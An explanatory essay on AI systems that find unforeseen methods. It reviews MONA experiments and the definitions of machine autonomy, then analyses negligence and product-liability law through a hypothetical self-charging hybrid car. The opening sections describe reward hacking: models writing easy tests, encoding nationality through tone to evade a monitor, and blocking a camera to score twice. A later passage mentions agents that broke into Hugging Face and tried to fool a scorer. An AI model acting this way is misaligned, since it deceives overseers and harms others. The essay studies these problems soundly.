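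Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use approval during training in a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so a machine can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA trains each step to maximise only *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens.

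Suppose running the hybrid's engine overnight to charge the battery burns 1 litre of fuel and saves 1.5 litres the next day. Ordinary training gives this method a total of +0.5, so the car learns it. Under MONA, the night's charging scores −1 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who thinks of the fumes will not approve, and nothing else rewards the method. But an overseer who thinks only about fuel might give it +1.5, and the car would learn it as before.

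Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs were better.

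In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training learned to hint at it through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

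The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single box, as intended.

The result depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model actually made from each summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because approval depended on the outcome.

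MONA also doesn't address cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may reduce performance, because a machine that learns only steps an overseer can appreciate will miss good methods that people don't understand. They think AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to reach this way. For this reason they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the risks from strange methods still limited. They published that advice in January 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

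MONA also needs an overseer with good enough judgement. In the main grid experiments, approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a designer facing a new task would not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with an overseer that had learned from examples. In the published results for a neural network trained on the same grid, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA training with the original overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. With the best learned overseer, the agent never cheated either, but it mostly failed at the task and behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might recover much of the lost performance, but it would also give the agent more time to find mistakes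 in its overseer's judgement.

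## Does an unforeseen method make a robot autonomous?

Limits, checks and approvals leave a robot less freedom to choose its own method, and many people would call that freedom autonomy. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, observes that "autonomous" has become a common label for computer systems that can operate in ways people cannot foresee. In that sense, the hybrid was autonomous the night it started its engine in the garage. The engineering, military and legal definitions mostly don't support this usage, and the philosophical ones support it even less.

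### What do the definitions require?

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), an international standard, defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks without human intervention, using the machine's current state and what it senses, and requires a robot to have some degree of autonomy. BSI, the British standards body, lists the 2021 version as current but under review. The 2025 draft replacement keeps the definition and counts industrial robots as robots. Even a welding arm that repeats the same motions all day should therefore have a little autonomy, although its programmer can predict every movement.

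The standard for AI is much more demanding. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a system is autonomous only if it can change its goal, or the use its makers intended for it, without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", which is close to what the robotics standard calls autonomous. The hybrid is autonomous under the robotics standard but probably not under the AI standard, since it kept the goal of saving fuel. Someone could argue that it changed its use, from a vehicle to a parked generator, but that argument would be just as good if the designers had foreseen the change.

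bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute, points out that the AI standard contradicts several definitions in which people fix the goal beforehand. In one from NIST, for example, human operators or another system assign the machine its goals. The entry also explains why unpredictability so often accompanies autonomy. Fire alarms and airbags act without human control too, but their designers can program each response. When a task is too complex for that, even the developers can't always predict what the system will do. Unpredictability is then a side effect of giving machines harder tasks.

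The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, doesn't count machines that follow prescriptive rules without deviation as autonomous. By the board's definition, an autonomous system must devise possible courses of action and choose between them, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and its situation. The hybrid's planner does something like this. So does a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every continuation, though anyone with a chart of the game can predict its moves. The board listed "goal definition", the ability of a system to set its own goals, among abilities that might become available in the long term.

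The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) comes closest to making unpredictability part of the definition of autonomy. An automated aircraft follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows them can predict its output. An autonomous aircraft understands higher-level intent and can decide what to do without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be, as with the drive to the airport in Yudkowsky's example. The phrase "may not be" means that unpredictable actions are allowed but not required. Planners also don't fit the contrast with automation, because they follow predefined rules but can surprise even people who know those rules.

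The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the document. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Parliament received in April 2023, Watts supports two criticisms of the document's definition of autonomy: machines may never be able to understand higher-level intent, and many other states define autonomy differently. Watts recommends moving closer to the definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator.

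The choice of definition matters for the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The UK document called it automated, but it seems to fit the US wording for an autonomous weapon. Its crew can predict fairly reliably that it will shoot at whatever its sensors identify as an incoming missile.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of on what it has perceived and learned. A robot vacuum cleaner can gain autonomy by learning where dirt collects in a particular home. Its designer has never seen the home, so surprises become more likely, but anyone could guess that the robot will spend longer under the dining table. Under this definition, a planner that surprises its designer gains no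 autonomy by doing so if it used only the map and the list of actions that the designer supplied.

Lawmakers have used the word "autonomy" without setting a threshold for it. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its introductory text explains as some independence from human involvement. That text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, defines AI in similar terms but does not define autonomy. Neither definition of AI includes unpredictability.

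The EU's Machinery Regulation describes autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. bidt objects that a machine would then stop being autonomous as soon as one of these functions failed, although it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. Under a rule like this, the hybrid car might have stopped counting as autonomous when it did something nobody expected.

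| Definition | What it requires | Must the method be unpredictable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, robotics | Doing intended tasks without human intervention | No | Current, under review |
| ISO/IEC, AI | Changing its own goal or intended use | No | Published in 2022 |
| Defense Science Board | Composing and choosing courses of action | No, but following fixed rules is not enough | Advice only |
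| UK Ministry of Defence | Understanding intent and deciding how to act on it | No, but single actions may be | Withdrawn |
| US Directive 3000.09, quoted by Watts | Selecting and engaging targets without further action by an operator | No | Issued in January 2023 for up to ten years |
| Russell and Norvig | Relying on experience more than on the designer's knowledge | No | Textbook definition |
| EU AI Act | Some independence from human involvement | No | Definition has applied since February 2025 |
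| California Civil Code | Leaves autonomy undefined | No | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety functions that work without constant operator involvement | No | Due to apply from January 2027 |

### How much do people leave to the software?

Researchers who study software agents usually treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths a person wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs. At the fourth, the "multi-step agent", people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how to use them, and whether to continue. At the highest level, a "fully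 autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

The hybrid is roughly a multi-step agent. Its designers gave it the engine, brakes and battery to work with, and it chose which to use and when. People set the goal at every level of the scale, and even the sample code for a fully autonomous agent begins with a user's request.

Mitchell and colleagues expect behaviour to become less consistent as people hand over more control, but they don't use unpredictability to define the levels. They also avoid claiming that these systems have agency. Philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and capacity to act for reasons, and nobody has established that AI agents have such mental states.

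In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, Abungu (2026) adopts the scale and calls systems at the top two levels "truly technically autonomous". Abungu argues that unpredictability results from developers' choices, such as putting accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability, and is not built into advanced AI. If so, two systems at the same level could differ a good deal in predictability.

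A robot's autonomy can also change while its method stays the same. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability and its surroundings. Suppose the hybrid's planner produces the plan "run the engine from 11 p.m." The car has more autonomy if the owner can only watch than if the owner has to approve the plan before the car acts, even though the plan is equally surprising in both cases.

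*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of scales of autonomy, concludes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though it follows other authors in including them. That conclusion depends on the scale. Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy as the ability to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done that, although they were still working on a task that OpenAI had given them.

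### Whose goals are they?

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguishes two kinds of freedom that these scales tend to combine. Executive autonomy is the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. Motivational autonomy is the freedom to set one's own goals. In a 1995 paper, Castelfranchi argued that an agent with its own goals adopts another's goal only when doing so serves one of them. A taxi driver, for example, takes you to the airport to earn the fare, and can refuse. The hybrid had a good deal of executive autonomy, but it had no goals of its own and could not refuse to save fuel.

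Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, also writing in 1995, reserved the word "autonomous" for agents that generate their own goals. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include a cup while somebody is using it to hold tea, because the cup then serves a purpose, even though that purpose comes from the tea drinker. An autonomous agent also needs motivations, which are desires or preferences that lead it to form goals. By their definition, an unforeseen method does not make a robot autonomous, because a robot could find new ways to carry tea without having a motive for carrying it.

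Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay set a lower standard for autonomy in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991). They argued that a system needs the right kinds of goals and the ability to select among them, but does not have to create new ones. A household robot might have to keep its battery charged, keep the floor clean and answer the door, and decide which to do first. Visitors who don't know how it ranks these goals may find it erratic, but an engineer who knows the ranking and the sensor readings could predict what it will do next. Covrigaru and Lindsay concluded that the features that make a system autonomous also make it look non-deterministic, even when it is fully deterministic. Autonomy therefore often makes a system seem unpredictable to observers, but a system doesn't have to be unpredictable to be autonomous.

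It isn't always easy to tell which kind of autonomy a machine is showing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to understand a scorer, which nobody had asked them to do. They seem to have done this to help them pass their task, so it fits executive autonomy better, even though it looks like a goal of their own. The agent that refused to join them is a more interesting case because it turned down a goal that other agents had proposed, though training may have given it the standard it used to refuse.

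The philosopher Margaret Boden treats autonomy as having several aspects, each of which comes in degrees. Behaviour is more autonomous when it depends on the creature's own history as well as its present situation, when the mechanisms that direct it arose within the creature instead of being imposed from outside, and when the creature can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. After a month on the road, the hybrid has some of the first two, because its charging habits depend on its fuel records and no engineer wrote those habits. It has almost none of the third, because it cannot weigh the fuel saved against what the method might do to the people in the house.

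In 2005, Pim Haselager observed that roboticists and philosophers largely meant different things by "autonomy". Roboticists meant that a machine could perform a task independently, while philosophers meant the capacity to choose one's own goals. Haselager suggested that a system makes goals its own by having a body and constantly working to keep that body stable. An animal that fails to find food will die. The hybrid also sought energy, but an empty battery would not have harmed it, and it charged only because a full one improved its score.

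Immanuel Kant's sense of the word is stricter still. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) traces "autonomy" to the Greek words for self and law, and quotes Kant's description of it as the property by which the will is "a law to itself". A law has to be universal, so someone who simply pursues whatever they happen to want is not autonomous in this sense, and a robot would not be autonomous just because it set its own goals. Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?*, argues that people can choose to submit to laws they give themselves, whereas machines always remain subject to laws from outside, so on this view calling a machine autonomous is a metaphor.

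Some researchers would stop calling machines autonomous. The TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* presents an argument by Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives about the robot in the *Terminator* films. The robot adapts and makes decisions, but they think it can hardly be autonomous when somebody else sets its overall goals and limits. This standard may be too strict to be useful, since employers and laws set goals and limits for people too. The Defense Science Board says that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense.

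### Dice and people of principle

Being unpredictable does not make something autonomous. Nobody can predict which face of a fair die will come up, but the die has no goal and chooses nothing.

Many cheaper robot lawnmowers drive in a straight line until they reach the edge of the lawn, turn by a random angle and set off again. More advanced ones map the lawn and plan an efficient route, often in parallel strips. An owner can see which strip the planning mower will cut next, and would find it much harder to guess where the random mower will be in ten minutes. But the planning mower comes closer to what the Defense Science Board means by autonomy.

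People can also be both autonomous and predictable. If you ask a scrupulously honest friend to lie to your employer, you can predict the refusal because you know the principle behind it, but the decision is still your friend's own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when he broke with the Church. Luther was not denying responsibility for the decision. Autonomy in Kant's sense means governing yourself by a law, and the more firmly people do this, the easier they are to predict for anyone who knows the law.

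Someone who still thinks surprise matters could answer that dice are the wrong comparison. A die is unpredictable because of how it bounces, whereas the hybrid was unpredictable because it had worked out something its designers had not. On this view, unpredictability shows autonomy when it comes from the machine's own reasons.

This is a better argument, but only the reasons support its conclusion, and the unpredictability adds nothing. Suppose two identical hybrids are parked on identical open driveways. An engineer has simulated the night for the first car and knows that it will start its engine at eleven, but nobody has done this for the second. Both cars run the same software on the same inputs, and both start at eleven because a full battery will save fuel the next day. Only the second car surprises anyone, but it would be strange to conclude that only the second car is autonomous. If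 unpredictability made a car autonomous, the same car could also be autonomous for its owners but not for the engineer, because a method is unpredictable only to particular people.

Knowing a machine's reasons usually makes the machine easier to predict, which is why Dragan and colleagues' formula for predictable motion starts from the robot's goal.

Surprise can still be evidence that a machine chose its own method. Suppose machines that choose their own methods surprise their owners in 30% of weeks, while machines that repeat fixed motions do so in 5% of weeks because of faults. If an owner initially thinks the two types are equally likely, one surprising week raises the probability that the machine chooses its own methods from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. The evidence gets weaker as faults become more common. Cowling's robot arm surprised people by not moving at all, which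 nobody would take as a sign of independence.

The hybrid car may not have had reasons of its own. It started the engine because doing so scored well, which is a reason in a weak sense. Haselager's question of whether the reason was the car's or its designers' applies here too, and the designers chose the score. At most, the reply supports executive autonomy, which the designers gave the car when they let it experiment.

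### Agency and unpredictability in law

Some legal scholars have used the word "emergence" for both unpredictability and agency. Calo's 2015 article lists emergence among the features that set robots apart, meaning roughly that a robot can behave usefully in ways that people did not anticipate. Cofone's *Servers and Waiters* (2018) divides emergence into unpredictability, which is how the robot's behaviour looks to the people around it, and agency, which concerns the robot's own perspective and determines how far it could respond directly to legal incentives.

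In law, unpredictability affects whether people could have foreseen what the robot did, and so whether they are liable for it, while agency affects whether it would make sense to hold the robot itself responsible (discussed in a later section). Cofone believed in 2018 that no AI had agency yet, so only unpredictability mattered for the time being.

Cofone's example of unpredictability without agency is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016. It began posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours. Cofone thinks Microsoft might be responsible in some way, but that the law should not treat the case as if Microsoft's staff had typed the messages, because Tay's behaviour was hard to anticipate.

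To help courts find suitable comparisons for a new machine, Cofone rates some familiar things on both scales:

| Comparison | Agency | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Very high | Very high |
| Child | High | High |
| Domesticated animal | Low | Low |
| Wild animal | Low | Very high |
| Corporation | Very low | Low |
| Tool | Very low | Very low |

Cofone rates a wild animal as being as unpredictable as an adult but having little agency, which supports treating unpredictability and agency separately. They vary together in most of the other rows, which may be why people confuse them. Cofone describes the ratings as averages and accepts that some adults are very predictable. The low agency rating for corporations is harder to accept. If agency means responding to legal incentives, a company that changes its products to avoid a fine seems to have plenty of it, although its managers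 do the responding.

AI agents have also changed since 2018. When the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to fool the scorer, they were trying to evade a rule, but they were still responding to it and to the prospect of its enforcement. This falls some way short of understanding a law and accepting it as binding, but it also differs from what Tay did.

### Why do unpredictable machines seem to have minds?

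Unpredictability and autonomy are very different, but experiments by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, help explain why people connect them. The researchers proposed that people attribute human qualities to things partly to understand and control their surroundings, so an object that is hard to predict should seem more human.

Their results supported this. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to describe them as having minds of their own. When the researchers made a gadget or robot seem less predictable, people attributed more of a mind to it. People also did this when the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to master the machine's behaviour. In brain scans, attributing a mind to a machine engaged areas similar to those people use to think about other people's minds.

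The computer finding is only a correlation, and people who see their computers as wilful may remember more malfunctions. The experiments that varied unpredictability do not have this problem. But a malfunctioning computer has no more executive autonomy than a working one, so people can attribute a mind to a machine that has not chosen a method.

Later experiments suggest that it also matters who benefits from the unexpected action. Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that sometimes cheated, either by announcing the wrong winner or by changing its gesture after seeing the other player's. People engaged more with the robot and attributed more mental states to it when it cheated.

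A robot that changes its gesture also moves more, which might have explained part of the result. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) therefore tested 83 participants with a robot that changed its gesture in every condition. It switched from losing to winning, from winning to losing, or from either one to a tie. People were more likely to notice the change when the robot turned a loss into a win, and far more likely to protest. An unexpected movement produced this reaction only when it helped the robot at the person's expense.

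Van der Woerdt and Haselager found a related effect with videos of a robot failing at tasks. In some videos the robot seemed unable to do the task, and in others it seemed not to be trying. People attributed more agency to the robot when it seemed not to be trying.

These reactions fit the idea that people look for reasons behind surprising behaviour and infer a mind when they find one. The hybrid's owners might well have said that their car "wanted" to save fuel, which could have made them overconfident about predicting it. In the last of their studies, Waytz and colleagues found that thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. An owner who thinks of the car as thrifty may feel able to guess what it will do next, yet fail to foresee the engine running in the garage.

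## What must a manufacturer have been able to foresee?

The owners' relatives could not sue the hybrid for the deaths, so they would sue the manufacturer. The case may depend on whether the court describes the cause as exhaust poisoning, which every car designer knows about, or as an engine that started itself at night to charge a battery, which almost none would have predicted. Lawyers call this choosing a level of generality.

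### Foreseeability in a negligence claim

In the United States, people who sue for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their injury. They must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between the breach and the injury was close enough to justify liability. Abungu explains that courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause.

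A judge decides whether the manufacturer owed a duty. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car maker could owe a duty to anyone it could foresee injuring, not only its direct customer. The hybrid's maker could therefore owe a duty to a guest in the spare room. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, partly because they think juries should weigh such facts later. Most states still consider it, and most of their judges look closely at the particular injury rather than the general class of danger.

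A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty by being careless. One guide is Judge Learned Hand's formula, which says that omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. *P* must be the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. Breach does not depend on the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example in which two equally drunk friends drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they created the same dangers.

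Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. A Connecticut court asked whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Juries usually decide this too, but here they look at what actually happened to the claimant.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

English courts once held careless people liable for all the direct results of their actions. The Privy Council, which was then Australia's final court of appeal, rejected that rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, caught fire, and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage, so they were not liable for it.

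The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 they won. They had presented different evidence, and the Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can therefore depend on what the claimant proves was known at the time.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) concerned a foreseeable kind of harm that happened in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough.

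It is hard to separate the kind of harm from the way it happens. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the cover reacted with the liquid, which erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that burns from a splash were foreseeable, but it treated the eruption as a different danger, so the man lost. He would have won if the court had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid".

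Judges in the same case can disagree about what a defendant had to foresee. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat beside a block of flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council needed to foresee only that children might climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords held that the council should have foreseen that children would meddle with it and hurt themselves somehow, so the boy won.

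American law has a similar rule in section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of the Institute's examples, a man hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Section 29 does not itself specify how broadly to describe those risks.

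Kowert describes a New York case, *Derdiarian v. Felix*, that resembles *Hughes*. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court held that the contractor did not need to have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. But Abungu notes that claims can still fail on proximate cause when harm arises through an unexpected chain of events.

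### Foreseeability in product liability

Product liability depends on the product's condition as well as its maker's conduct. Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents* that the claimant must show the product was already defective when the buyer took control of it. This is hard to show for the hybrid, because the car acquired its charging habit after the sale.

Herbosch describes two ways of defining an AI product. The narrower definition covers only the product's current parameters and operations, so the hybrid may have been harmless when it was sold. The wider one also includes the learning algorithm and training process, which means the hybrid could have been defective from the start because its design allowed it to learn a dangerous habit. The wider definition seems better suited to a car whose makers deliberately let it experiment.

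A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own design, such as a faulty sensor, and the manufacturer is liable for it even if it took every reasonable care. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so lawyers usually treat them as design defects. Courts have several tests for design defects.

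Under section 2(b) of the Restatement's volume on product liability, a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. According to the Institute's commentary, courts should treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A manufacturer that never tested the hybrid unplugged could not rely on its ignorance of the result if reasonable testing would have included that test.

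The consumer expectations test depends less on what the maker could foresee. In California's version, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The maker has to foresee the use, here parking a car in a garage, but need not foresee the danger. California courts reserve this test for products that ordinary people know well enough to have expectations about their safety. Almost everyone expects a parked car not to kill them while they sleep, but few people could say how well a driverless car should handle a complicated junction.

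A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. Herbosch points out in his later article that makers of complex AI systems may struggle to convey the risks fully.

Some courts have gone further and treated the maker as if it had known of the danger. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), Oregon's Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable seller would have sold the product if it had known how dangerous it was, regardless of whether the seller could have known. No reasonable manufacturer would sell a car that it knew would poison a family, so the hybrid would almost certainly fail this test.

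### Applying the tests to the hybrid

The strength of a negligence claim would depend partly on which missing precaution the relatives blamed. Suppose four people died and the jury puts the harm at $40 million. A carbon monoxide sensor that stops the engine would have cost $20 per car. Before the sale, a reasonable designer would have estimated a one-in-a-million chance that, at some point in a car's life, a forgetful driver would leave the engine running in a garage and kill a household of this size. The expected harm from this risk alone is $40 per car, more than the sensor's cost. Leaving out the sensor was therefore negligent, even if nobody had thought of a car that starts itself.

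The relatives could instead argue that the car should have had a switch in the driver's seat. Suppose the switch costs $60 per car, including the fuel that owners could have saved by letting the car charge itself outdoors. The switch would not help when drivers get out and leave the engine running. If a reasonable designer would have estimated the chance of a fatal self-start at one in ten million, the expected harm is $4 per car, which is less than the cost of the switch, so leaving it out was not negligent.

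The sensor is therefore the better choice, but the relatives would still have to show proximate cause. Leaving out the sensor was careless because of the risk of exhaust poisoning in a garage, which is what killed the family. The manufacturer would reply that the sensor was meant for forgetful drivers, not for a car that starts charging itself. A court following *Hughes* would probably treat this as a difference in how the poisoning happened, while one following *Doughty* might treat it as a different danger.

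Kowert distinguishes two American approaches. Under the older one, the risk that led to the injury must have been serious enough on its own to make the conduct negligent. If the court describes that risk as a fatal self-start, it comes to $4, less than the sensor's $20 cost, and the relatives lose. If the court describes it as exhaust poisoning, they win. Under what Kowert considers the modern trend, the injury only has to result from one of the foreseeable risks that together made the conduct negligent. The two risks add up to $44, so the relatives can win even with the narrower description, provided that a self-start was foreseeable at all.

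The table gives likely results, assuming in each case that the court accepts the description at the top of the column.

| Question for the court | "Poisoning by exhaust" | "An engine started at night to charge a battery" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the maker owe a duty, in a state that looks at the particular injury? | Probably | Doubtful |
| Was leaving out a sensor negligent? | Yes, on the figures above | Not for this risk alone |
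| Was there proximate cause? | Probably | Doubtful |
| Was there a defect under section 2(b)? | Probably, since a sensor was a reasonable alternative | Only if reasonable testing would have revealed the habit |
| Was the car less safe than consumers expect? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a reasonable seller who knew of the danger have sold it? | No | No |
| Did the maker fail to warn? | Probably not, if the manual already mentioned exhaust fumes | Only if the maker could have foreseen the habit |

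The broader description usually helps the relatives, but not on the question of warnings. A manual that warned owners not to run the engine indoors would have covered exhaust poisoning, and the owners would have thought they were obeying it. They needed a warning that the car might start by itself, which the maker could have given only if it had foreseen that specific behavior, not just the general risk of exhaust poisoning.

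The manufacturer might also blame the owners for forgetting to plug the car in. Courts once used the doctrine of superseding cause to excuse a careless defendant when someone else's unforeseeable act came between the carelessness and the injury. Kowert argues that most courts now treat this as an ordinary question of foreseeability, and that juries can divide fault between the parties by percentage. Forgetting to plug in a car is very foreseeable, and it would be hard to call it negligent.

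### Can a machine cause an unforeseeable kind of harm?

In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Calo argues that the hybrid is a hard case because even the category of harm was unforeseeable. He notes that a company that demolishes a building is liable if the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, but a Washington court held in 1954 that a company was not liable when its blasting made mink on a nearby farm kill their young. Calo thinks the family's poisoning could be more like the mink case.

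The comparison does not help the hybrid's maker very much. In the Washington case, *Foster v. Preston Mill*, the farmer had told the company's manager what was happening to the mink, so the company knew about the danger before some of the deaths. The court still refused to apply strict liability, because frightening mink is not among the dangers that make blasting exceptionally hazardous. Poisonous exhaust, however, is one of the main dangers of running an engine indoors, and people have died because drivers unknowingly left keyless cars running in garages.

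The designers' testimony that they never imagined the poisoning doesn't settle the question either, because the test is what a reasonable designer would have anticipated. The designers had given the software control of the engine and permission to experiment. This weakens what might be Calo's best reply, that nobody expects a parked, empty car to be running.

Calo's more general worry is harder to answer. The 2015 article argues that some useful systems will surprise everyone involved, especially when they interact with one another, and that courts may need something other than foreseeability to decide who is liable. One example is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs reacted to one another and share prices briefly collapsed. In such a case, several machines may together cause harm that none of them would have caused alone.

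In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo's article, Balkin (2015) agrees that robots may strain traditional ideas of foreseeability. Anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will eventually injure somebody. But the people a victim might sue, such as the owner, the retailer, the hardware designer and several programmers, may not each be able to foresee how or when. Each may have changed a different layer of the system, and the combination of changes can create a dangerous bug. Foreseeability is therefore a problem even when the injury is of a familiar kind. For example, a supplier of battery software might not know that its code will end up in a car with a petrol engine.

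Balkin also expects people to be opportunistic, playing down their robots' unpredictability when they want to own what the robots create and emphasising it when the robots hurt somebody. For example, the hybrid's maker might advertise that the car can find its own ways to save fuel, then argue in court that nobody could have expected it to do so.

Herbosch thinks the problem is exaggerated, at least for now. Negligence law requires people to foresee a category of harm, and the categories are usually clear even when the system is unpredictable. For example, a driverless car may crash, and a diagnostic tool may misdiagnose a patient. Kowert reaches a similar conclusion about software developers. They must admit that they cannot predict exactly how a learning system will react to misuse, but courts following *Derdiarian* will probably ask only whether the misuse was foreseeable.

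Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, also favours a broad view. Under Weil's proposal on proximate cause, judges would hold liable developers who could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI has not displaced traditional doctrines such as foreseeability, even though it is difficult to see inside these systems.

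Herbosch's argument depends partly on AI systems having narrow tasks, a premise that has weakened since early 2025, now that a general-purpose model can control robot arms across dozens of tasks. Herbosch accepts that more capable AI could eventually make even the category of harm unpredictable, so Herbosch and Calo disagree mainly about how soon that will happen. So far, the harms have mostly been of familiar kinds. Hardly anyone could have predicted why OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, but breaking into another company's computers is a well-known kind of harm.

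A better example for Calo might be a hybrid car that learns to warm its battery on cold mornings by flashing its headlights, which triggers a seizure in a neighbour with epilepsy. Video game makers know about this danger, but a car designer might reasonably not have considered it. A court could find the harm unforeseeable if it described it as "a seizure caused by headlights", but obvious if it described it as "personal injury caused by a car".

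### Should courts relax the duty stage?

Abungu agrees that a foreseeable category of harm should be enough, but thinks earlier writers have not fully explained why courts should favour victims when foreseeability is in doubt. Abungu's explanation rests on "abstraction choices", the developers' choices that make a system unpredictable. Engineers define a part of a system by its inputs and outputs and leave other matters out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, takes water and beans as inputs without considering where they come from. To improve performance, AI developers similarly choose large neural networks over simpler models such as decision trees, and reward functions over rules for each situation. Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they chose to accept.

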